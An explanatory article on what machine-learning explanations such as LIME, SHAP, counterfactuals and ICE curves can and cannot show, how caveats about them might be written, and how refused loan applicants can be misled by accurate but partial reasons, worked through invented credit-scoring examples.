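# Telling people the limits of machine-learning explanations

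## What an explanation of a prediction is, and what a caveat adds

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) trace the need for such methods back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a component for explaining itself. Modern models, such as deep neural networks, are too complex for anyone to read directly, so most explanations now come from a second algorithm that probes the model and produces a simpler account. This algorithm makes its own assumptions and often approximates, and its output covers only some of the questions a person might ask.

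A caveat is a statement, number or graphic used to tell people about a limit of this kind, or a limit of the model or its prediction. Researchers call the person who receives an explanation the explainee, who may be a rejected loan applicant, a doctor or a data scientist.

### One refusal, explained three ways

An invented lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more out of 100. Its model gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of yearly income, up to 30, and one point for every two percentage points of their card limit that they leave unused, up to 50. It also gives 10 points for one open loan, 20 for two, 10 for three, and none for zero or for four or more. Nadia earns $20,000, uses 60% of her card limit and has four loans, so she scores 20 + 20 + 0 = 40 and the lender refuses her. Anyone can check an explanation of her score against this formula by hand, which nobody can do with real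 models because they have more inputs and the inputs interact.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. It needs something to compare Nadia with, usually a set of earlier applicants. Suppose their average score is 55, made up of 22 points for income, 29 for card use and 4 for loans. Nadia's shortfall of 15 then splits into −9 for card use, −4 for loans and −2 for income. (SHAP, a widely used method for computing attributions, gives exactly this split when a model only adds and the comparison covers all the earlier applicants.)

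A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For example, Nadia would have been approved if she had had three open loans instead of four. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discussed such explanations under European data protection law, as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it or change the next one.

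An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how one case's prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2013) introduced it by splitting an older plot, which showed only the average over all cases, into a separate curve for each case. Nadia's curve for loans rises from 40 points at zero loans to 50 at one and 60 at two, then falls to 50 at three and 40 at four.

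Each of these three types of explanation has a scope, which is the set of questions it can be used to answer correctly. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) sorts them by four questions a credit applicant might ask.

| | Which inputs mattered most? | Did this input push the score up or down? | Would raising it raise the score? | What change would reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
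| Feature attribution | yes | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactual explanation | no | no | no | yes |
| ICE curve | no | no | yes | yes |

Nadia's case shows why the table has so many noes. Her loans contributed −4. An applicant with no loans would also get −4 but would gain by taking one out, whereas Nadia would gain by closing one, so neither can learn from the attribution which way to move. The counterfactual mentions only loans, although card use lowered her score more than twice as much. Cutting card use to 40%, or earning $30,000, would also have won approval. An applicant with one loan is halfway up the ICE curve and could score higher, which looks like a weakness, but one loan adds more to the score than the average applicant gets, and the attribution is +6. One of the yeses also needs care, because a single ICE curve shows a single change correctly, but adding up the gains from several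 curves works only where the inputs do not interact, which happens to be the case here.

An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion drawn from an explanation that lacks the information to support it. Xuan and colleagues call explanations that invite such inferences "leaky" because they hide details of their construction that readers need to interpret them correctly. For example, Nadia can't tell from the number −4 that it is a comparison with other people.

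For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which shows feature attributions as highlighted regions. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) lists several ways to compute one, including covering parts of the image to see how the prediction changes. A map over a photograph of a mole can show that the model's output depended on the left edge, but not whether the colour or shape of that edge mattered, or whether the diagnosis is right.

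All these explanations describe the model rather than the world. Martens and colleagues point out that "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not credit-worthy?" are separate questions, and add that even data scientists trained in causal inference confuse the two. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) makes the same point about counterfactuals, which look causal but describe only the model's decision boundary unless they come from a causal model. Closing a loan would raise Nadia's score, but the lender's formula can't show whether doing so would make her more likely to repay.

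### Four things a caveat can be about

The lender could attach any of these sentences to Nadia's refusal letter:

- About the model: "Our model learned from applications made before 2023, and it misjudges about three applicants in ten."
- About this prediction: "About half of the people who score 40 would have repaid on time, so this was a close call."
- About the explanation method: "These contributions compare you with our average applicant. They do not show what would happen if you changed something."
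- About this particular explanation: "We recomputed this chart ten times with different samples of past applicants, and in two of the ten, income came ahead of loans."

People can easily mistake confidence in a prediction for confidence in its explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a German credit dataset in which a model confidently rejects an applicant called Alice. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two lists have no inputs in common because SHAP fills in "absent" inputs from a random sample of other people's records, and the sample changed between runs.

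Alice's case is striking, so rates across many predictions matter more. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger public dataset, Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction of one neural network five times and compared the runs in pairs. The top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. Borderline predictions generally had less stable explanations, but for several types of model on this dataset, the explanations of confident predictions were at least as unstable. If Alice had read in her letter that the model was 95% sure, she would therefore have learned little about whether to believe the three reasons printed underneath.

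Experiments on caveats have mostly tested caveats about the model or the prediction, and their results may not apply to caveats about explanations. Liao and Varshney argue that developers must understand the limits of approximate explanations and communicate them openly, but acknowledge that developers lacked principled ways to do so.

### Understanding, trust, reliance and calibration

We can judge whether a caveat worked only after deciding what it was meant to change. For Sokol and Flach, people reach understanding by reasoning from what they see with what they already know, and the test is whether they can apply the result to a new problem. Nadia could recite "minus nine for card use" and still have no idea what paying off the card would do. Understanding an explanation also includes recognising what it leaves unspecified, and a caveat about scope is supposed to supply that information.

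Trust is an attitude, a person's stated willingness to depend on a system, while reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows the system's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that the two can differ, since someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how good the system really is. The idea comes from research on operators of industrial automation. In that tradition, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In practice, therefore, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) holds that what matters is whether trust and reliance track the system's actual capability in the conditions users meet, which a high or low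 average does not show.

A numerical example shows why. A loan officer reviews 100 applications, each with the model's advice to approve or refuse. The advice is right on 70 and wrong on 30, and the officer at first follows 90% of both the right and the wrong advice. Then a caveat about the model's error rate appears on the screen. Here are two ways the officer might react.

| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
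|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the caveat | 63 | 27 | 90 | 66 |
| After, doubting all advice equally | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 |
| After, doubting mainly the wrong advice | 63 | 7 | 70 | 86 |

Reliance falls from 90 to 70 in both cases, and a trust questionnaire might well record the same drop, but one officer now makes 20 more correct decisions and the other makes eight fewer. In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the officer follows a share *q* of its advice regardless of quality, the share of correct decisions is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Lowering *q* reduces this share whenever *p* is above one half and increases it only when *p* is below one half.

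The officer in this example also can't tell from the caveat which 30 recommendations are bad. An officer who knows the applicants might work it out. Without that kind of knowledge, an officer who is given only an error rate can do little except trust every recommendation slightly less.

Many measurements give the same result for both officers. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agreed with the model, which would be 70 for each officer. Agreement also doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision, because the officer might have reached the same decision unaided. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments have people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again. This design allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance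 is how often people who started with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

The evidence on caveats about single predictions is especially unsettled. Liao and Varshney reported that studies had repeatedly found uncertainty figures more useful than explanations for helping people rely on a model appropriately. Five years later, Raees and Papangelis listed showing the model's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect, but they based this on only one experiment.

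Unlike the loan officer, Nadia does not choose whether to follow the refusal. But she can rely on the explanation by closing a loan or paying down a card because of it, so the calibration that matters for her is between her confidence in the reasons and their quality.

### How an explanation can be poor

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists seven ways an explanation can go wrong, each with an example from credit scoring. Four bear most directly on caveats. An unfaithful explanation is inconsistent with the model, for example when it cites stable employment but the model never uses employment. An unstable one changes between runs on the same data and model, as Alice's did. An irrelevant one does not fit the person's needs or has the wrong amount of detail, for instance by listing every input when most had no effect. An incoherent one is too complex or unclear for its reader, such as a SHAP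 chart sent to a layperson to explain a refusal. The other three are explanations that reveal private or proprietary information, that nobody needed, or that someone cherry-picked to hide an awkward reason such as gender. Martens and colleagues drew the list from experience and the literature, and they leave the frequency and harm of each fault to future research.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to put into a caveat. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision process, and warns that people who receive an unfaithful explanation may draw wrong conclusions and act on them. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful from how sensible it sounds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls that quality plausibility and strictly distinguishes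 it from faithfulness. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either, so they use substitute tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A refusal letter that called its explanation "90% faithful" would therefore need a further caveat naming the test that produced the number.

Instability is easier to report, since the lender can run the method again. Instability can also appear between models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models built on Taiwanese credit-card data and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept their ranks, while the ranks of those in between changed. The study advises extra scrutiny before a lender includes these middle-ranked inputs in explanations for customers.

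A caveat is probably the wrong remedy for an irrelevant or incoherent explanation. Someone who cannot read a SHAP chart gains little from a note on how SHAP works, and would do better with a counterfactual. Nadia's three explanations are all exactly true of the model, but any of them could still mislead her if she used it to answer the wrong question.

Martens and colleagues use "caveats" to mean the harms that follow from poor explanations, such as wrong decisions and privacy breaches. The word alludes to *caveat emptor*, since at present the buyer must beware. They would rather have developers disclose the risks to regulators in advance. But a regulator is a different audience from Nadia, and a disclosure that satisfies one may do nothing for the other. Assessing a caveat therefore requires knowing what the developer or researcher disclosed (a limit of the model, the prediction, the method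 or the particular explanation), to whom, when, and what changed afterwards in people's understanding, trust or behaviour. The disclosure might come during onboarding (whatever users see before they start using a system), beside the explanation, or only after someone asks a question that the explanation cannot answer.

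## What a feature-importance chart assumes: LIME and SHAP

Writing a caveat about an explanation method requires knowing what the method assumes. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known ways to compute a feature attribution, and people usually see the results of both as a bar chart with one bar per input. The charts look alike, but the two methods calculate them differently, and each depends on settings that the chart does not show.

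### LIME: fitting a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a simple one close to a single case. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME explains one of its verdicts in five steps:

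1. Represent the post as a list of switches, one for each word, all turned on.
2. Make a large number of copies of the post, each with a random selection of words switched off.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original post.
5. Fit a linear model (a weighted sum of the switches) to the recorded outputs, using only a few words and counting errors on the heavily weighted copies for more.

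The coefficients of this linear model become the bars. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, the sum runs over all the copies *z*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which here simply forbids *g* from using more than a set number of words. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original. The number σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When it is small, only near-identical copies count, and when it is large, almost all copies count equally.

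LIME can be very useful. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's bars showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the switches can't express some patterns. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of highlighted patches can show that the overall tint is responsible. Second, if the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully.

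The width σ is harder for a reader to notice. Suppose a model has one input and returns its absolute value, *f*(*x*) = |*x*|, so its graph is a V with the point at zero. We want to explain the prediction at *x* = 0.5, on the right arm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace LIME's gradual weights with a window in which all points count equally, and fit the best straight line inside it.

| Window around 0.5 | Slope of the best line |
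|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.69 |
| −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.37 |
| −9.5 to 10.5 | 0.07 |

The narrowest window contains only the right arm, where the slope is exactly 1. Wider windows take in more of the left arm, which slopes the other way and flattens the line. A chart would show a single bar, and depending on the window, its length could suggest that the feature matters a lot or hardly at all. Each length is correct for its own window. Someone considering a move from 0.5 to 0.6 needs the slope from the narrowest window. All four slopes are wrong for a move to −1.5, because every line predicts that the output will fall, when it rises by 1.

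Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is on the sampled copies and showing the user that estimate, which would be a caveat about a particular explanation. This would help only partly here. The line fitted from −1.5 to 2.5 accounts for about 40% of the variation in the output, so its low score would be an appropriate warning. The line fitted from 0 to 1 would score 100% and still be useless for inputs below zero, because the score measures the fit inside the window and not whether the window suits the reader's question.

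LIME also generates the copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this randomness because it gives distant copies little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights and penalty were rules of thumb. They started from three properties that an attribution should have: the bars should add up to the prediction, a missing input should get no credit, and an input's bar should not shrink if the model changes so that the input contributes more. They showed that the only additive attribution with all three properties is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

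For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output we expect when we know only the inputs in *S*. The formula gives the same result as revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when input *i* appears, and averaging that change over every possible order.

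The difficulty is in *v*(*S*), because most models can't run with inputs missing. Something has to fill the gaps, and there are two main ways to do it:

- The interventional expectation fills the gaps with values from other people's records, whatever the known inputs are.
- The conditional expectation fills them only from people who share the known inputs.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the two differ. In this adapted version, a bank issues a debit card with every current account and never without one. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The model has two inputs, *x*₁ for the account and *x*₂ for the card, but uses only the account (*f* = *x*₁). The average prediction is 0.5 and an applicant with both gets 1, so SHAP has to divide the remaining 0.5 between the two inputs.

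| What we know | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Account only | 1 | 1 |
| Card only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two calculations differ only in the third row, where we know that the applicant has a card. The interventional calculation still draws the account value from all applicants and gives 0.5. The conditional calculation draws it only from cardholders, all of whom have accounts, and gives 1.

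The inputs can be revealed in two orders. In the interventional column, the account adds 0.5 in both orders and the card adds nothing, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

The interventional values show which inputs the program responds to, and the conditional values show how much each input would help someone guess the output, so neither result is a bug. Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version because an input the model doesn't use should get zero. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, separately from how accounts and cards are related in the world.

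The interventional calculation, however, runs the model on people who do not exist, in this case cardholders without accounts. If the bank had trained *f* = *x*₂ instead, the model would treat every real applicant exactly as before, but the interventional attributions would switch to 0 and 0.5, while the conditional ones would stay at 0.25 each. An engineer checking the program would want to know about the switch. A regulator worried about discrimination might need the conditional attributions instead. If the second input were the applicant's sex, an interventional attribution of zero would correctly show that the program does not use it, but would hide that the decisions split perfectly by sex.

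Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their approximations could assume that the inputs are independent, which makes the expectations interventional. Their proof that only one attribution has the three properties takes *v* as given, so it doesn't determine which *v* to use. Nadia's split of −9, −4 and −2 was interventional. If applicants with higher incomes tend to leave more of their card limits unused, the conditional split would be different, and a letter with only the sentence "we compared you with our average applicant" would fit both splits.

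In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions. They group the hidden choices under five headings: what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare the case with, which path to follow between the two, what counts as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. They think that when two charts conflict, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed.

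More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs move together. In the bank example, training could produce either *f* = *x*₁ or *f* = *x*₂, since both fit the data perfectly. A faithful ranking would put *x*₁ first for one model and *x*₂ first for the other, a stable ranking would be the same for both, and a complete ranking would have to put one input above the other. Reporting the inputs as tied avoids the contradiction, but a ranked chart has no obvious way to show ties.

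### When two methods explain the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such conflicts arise in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. All 25 used methods like LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree.

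The participants used "disagreement" to mean that explanations had different top inputs, ranked the inputs differently, or showed an input's bar pointing in opposite directions. They didn't mean different numbers, since 24 of the 25 thought the raw values of different methods weren't comparable. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that gave bankruptcy opposite signs.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. They used data on criminal defendants, credit applicants, news articles and photographs. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods rank the inputs in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

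On a neural network trained on the defendant data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on which word belonged in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of an image, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001 with each other.

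Random sampling can't account for much of this disagreement. The SHAP calculation for the defendants was exact because it covered all 128 combinations of inputs, and Krishna and colleagues ran the other sampling methods until more samples made little difference. The disagreement is a separate problem from the instability of Alice's SHAP explanations. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) call explanations that conflict across methods incompatible. They expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because the two rest on different assumptions.

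Two charts can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The disagreement becomes a problem when people choose between the charts without knowing what each one measures, and the last part of the study suggests that they do. Another 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and picked one to rely on. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third were about one chart matching their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Almost a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

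The study's best-known figure is that 86% of participants resolved disagreements with ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. That figure covers only the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no method, and two used some measure such as faithfulness. The result is a reason for concern, but the group is too small to give a reliable rate for the profession.

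### What the impossibility theorem rules out

So far the worry has been that readers don't know which question a chart answers. Readers very often use a chart to work out how the output would change if an input changed, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved something stronger about that question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. When a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

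The invented lender can show how the proof works. It gives 10 points for three open loans and none for four or five. A rival lender could use the same model, except that it gives nothing for three loans and 10 points for five. If as many past applicants have three loans as have five, the average applicant still gets 4 points for loans. Nadia, who has four, still gets none, so her attribution is −4 at both lenders. But she would gain points by closing a loan at the first lender and by opening one at the second.

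Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, provided the models under consideration are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and the comparison data include cases some distance from the one being explained. So no rule for reading the chart is reliable. For example, a reader might want a rule for telling whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises and its worst-case chance of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

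A positive bar therefore does not imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a bar of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that used Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measured result. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

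The limits of the theorem matter as much as its content. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so that methods must disagree. It is narrower than that:

- It does not make attributions false. Nadia's −4 is a correct comparison with other applicants at both lenders.
- It does not cover every method. A plain gradient, for instance, is reliable for sufficiently small changes.
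- It does not apply when the reader knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, dividing an attribution by the applicant's distance from the average recovers the exact effect of the input.
- It concerns the worst case over all the models allowed, so real models might behave better.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the last point by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tried to use attributions to tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing on images. The networks were small by current standards, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that attributions would work better on larger,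 more flexible ones.

Their remedy is to change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. An ICE curve does this for one input. They calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have an over 90% chance of detecting whether any of ten pixels affects a model's output, and that assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. A lender with a few dozen inputs and a fast model could easily run these tests.

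### Whether people notice an incorrect attribution

The theorem is about correct attributions that people use for the wrong purpose. Charts can also be incorrect, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects what people learn about a model. Earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with obviously wrong ones, using images that people could judge for themselves without the explanation.

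The participants were 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who saw wiggly curves overlaid with a coloured heatmap. A simulated AI put each curve in class A if it had a peak in a particular stretch and in class B if it had a valley there. The stretch moved from curve to curve, and the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so only the heatmap showed where to look. Participants guessed the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without.

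Baer and colleagues showed one group of participants a heatmap that covered all of the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch but looked equally convincing.

| Heatmap's overlap with the decisive stretch | People in group | Average share of the AI's answers predicted | People who could name the AI's rule |
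|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

In this task, people given explanations that were 70% correct (70% overlap) did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower than at full overlap (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and reducing overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points.

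Individual scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody predicted more than 15. Poor explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the answers, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

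People were not good at telling which group they were in. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated with performance only when the heatmap was fully correct, and then only modestly. People's sense that they understand a chart is therefore weak evidence that the chart is accurate. A lender that asked its customers whether its charts were clear would learn little about whether the charts were correct.

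Baer and colleagues could set the explanations' correctness exactly because they built the AI's rule themselves and used no real model or explanation method. Real attributions may be wrong in ways other than pointing slightly to one side. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### The caveat, written twice

Suppose that the lender replaces its formula with a real model that nobody can read, and sends Nadia a SHAP chart with her refusal. A caveat for her could run:

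> This chart compares your application with those of our past applicants. The longest bars mark the details that moved your score furthest from those applicants' average score. The chart does not show what would happen if you changed something. To raise your score, you might need a higher value for one of these details, a lower value, or a change to something else. Another standard method could put the bars in a different order. If you ask us what would change our decision, we will test possible changes on the model.

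For a data scientist at the lender, with invented settings:

> This chart shows interventional SHAP values for the score, estimated from 2,000 sampled combinations of inputs. The comparison data are 500 random applications from 2025 with a mean score of 55, and the values add up to the score minus 55. The method ignores correlations when it fills in absent inputs, so some model runs describe applicants who could not exist. Income and card limit correlate at 0.6, and conditional values would share credit between them differently. You can't read the effect of changing an input from the sign or size of its value, but you can find it by rerunning the model over the range that matters to you.

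Anyone presenting a LIME chart would need to report the neighbourhood width, the distance measure, the number of samples and the quality of the fit. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of this kind for studies that report attributions.

Nadia's version leaves out the difference between interventional and conditional values. If her postcode has no bar, she can't tell whether the model ignores postcodes or whether people from her postcode do just as badly because of other inputs. "Could put the bars in a different order" could also mean anything from a rare swap at the bottom of the chart to a new main reason, and she may respond by doubting all the bars equally. The last sentence is probably the most useful, but it only helps if the lender runs the test.

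The data scientist's version keeps the settings but doesn't explain how they affect the result. It gives a correlation of 0.6, but someone would have to compute whether Nadia's main reason would stay the same with conditional values. Readers also need to know what the settings mean, and many practitioners who use these tools may not. The version also can't include the share of the chart that is correct, which Baer and colleagues controlled, because the lender has no known correct answers to check a real model's chart against.

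## Reasons given to refused loan applicants

A lender that refuses someone in the United States must give its principal reasons, usually as a short list of phrases such as "length of employment". A counterfactual explanation instead gives the applicant a figure to aim for. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, group the two together because each picks out only a few of the model's inputs. A principal reason justifies the refusal by telling the applicant what counted against her, while a counterfactual advises her on what to do next. Either can be completely accurate and still not help her, because its usefulness depends on assumptions she can't see.

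### A raise that was not enough

A hypothetical lender scores applicants by adding twice their income, in thousands of dollars, to their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. Ines earns $46,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 95. The lender refuses her and tells her that $2,500 more income would have been enough. This is true, since 2 × 48.5 + 3 = 100. Ines finds a new job that pays exactly $48,500 and reapplies. Her years in her current job are now zero, so she scores 97 and the lender refuses her again.

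| What Ines does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the first time | $46,000 | 3 | 95 | refused |
| Changes jobs for $2,500 more | $48,500 | 0 | 97 | refused |
| Changes jobs for $4,000 more | $50,000 | 0 | 100 | approved |
| Stays two years, with a $1,000 raise each year | $48,000 | 5 | 101 | approved |
| Stays five years with no raise | $46,000 | 8 | 100 | approved |

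The lender's advice assumed that Ines could change one input and keep the other fixed. Barocas and colleagues use the same two inputs to show how this assumption can fail. Someone who moves to a better-paid job may still fall short of approval, while someone who waits for a raise may need less extra income than the explanation called for. Ines could have got the loan with a raise of $2,000 instead of $2,500 if she had stayed in her job.

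The advice also assumed that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. Ines can't increase her income directly. She could ask for a raise, work longer hours or change employers, and each option takes a different amount of time and affects the rest of her application differently. Following the advice may also affect the rest of her life. Someone told that he needs more years in his job might turn down a new one with better health insurance, which could be a bad trade for a loan. The lender knows nothing about his health and could give better advice only by collecting much more private information. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives in order to respect their choices.

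Lay readers sometimes infer too much from a correct counterfactual, but Ines could have made her mistake without being careless, because she may not have known that the lender counted her years in the job. Barocas and colleagues point out that people pursue other goals while they follow the advice, so they can easily change an input that nobody told them to keep the same.

The advice also depends on the model staying the same. Lenders routinely retrain credit models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change, so the lender might require 102 points by the time Ines gets her raise. Even if the model doesn't change, applicants can move in the recommended direction, miss the target and be refused again. Nadia needed to go from four loans to three. If she pays off all four to be safe, she still gets no points for loans and the lender refuses her again.

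### Who picks the reasons

Usually, several changes would have led to approval, and the lender or its software selects which to mention. Counterfactual methods normally look for the smallest change, but they need a common scale to compare a change in income with a change in years in the job. Most take it from the spread of values in the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another whose data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender with $7,500 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would count the income as a year and a half and advise waiting, while the second would count it as three quarters of a year and advise earning more. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant.

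Principal reasons involve a similar choice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the American rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, accepts various methods and describes two of them. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One takes the average over people who only just passed, and the other over all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give Ines different reasons:

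| Comparison group | Average points for income | Average points for years in job | Ines's gap on income | Ines's gap on years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 90 | 11 | +2 | −8 |
| All applicants | 100 | 6 | −8 | −3 |

Applicants who barely passed tend to have modest incomes and long employment, so the first method gives "length of employment" as the only reason. The second method lists income first. Both answers are acceptable. The counterfactual, which uses neither average, mentions only income because changing income is the shorter way to reach 100 points. Ines would have been better off with the vague phrase "length of employment", which sets no target but might have made her reconsider leaving her job.

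For a score that only adds points, the second method ranks the inputs in the same order as interventional SHAP values. A more complicated model has no separate points for each input, so the lender has to produce them with something like SHAP, which has hidden settings.

Two other choices could harm applicants more seriously. First, a method that favours changes people can easily make may hide that the decision depended mostly on something they cannot change, such as race. The applicant would wrongly conclude that she could have changed the outcome, and she would miss a ground for contesting it. Second, lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual must be calculated for a loan at a particular rate. A lender could choose the rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

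### The caveat Ines needed

The lender could have written:

> We would have approved you if you had earned $48,500 and everything else in your application had been the same. We also count the years you have spent in your current job. If you change jobs, that count goes back to zero and you will need $50,000. If you stay, the income you need falls by $500 with each further year. These figures come from the formula we use today, and we may change it. We recommend asking us to check your plan before you act on them.

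The standard phrase "if nothing else had been different" is the least helpful part. The caveat is correct, but on its own it leaves Ines to guess which other things matter. The next three sentences prevent her mistake by adding to the explanation. Other mistakes may often be preventable in the same way, because a lender that knows exactly how its advice could go wrong can usually give better advice.

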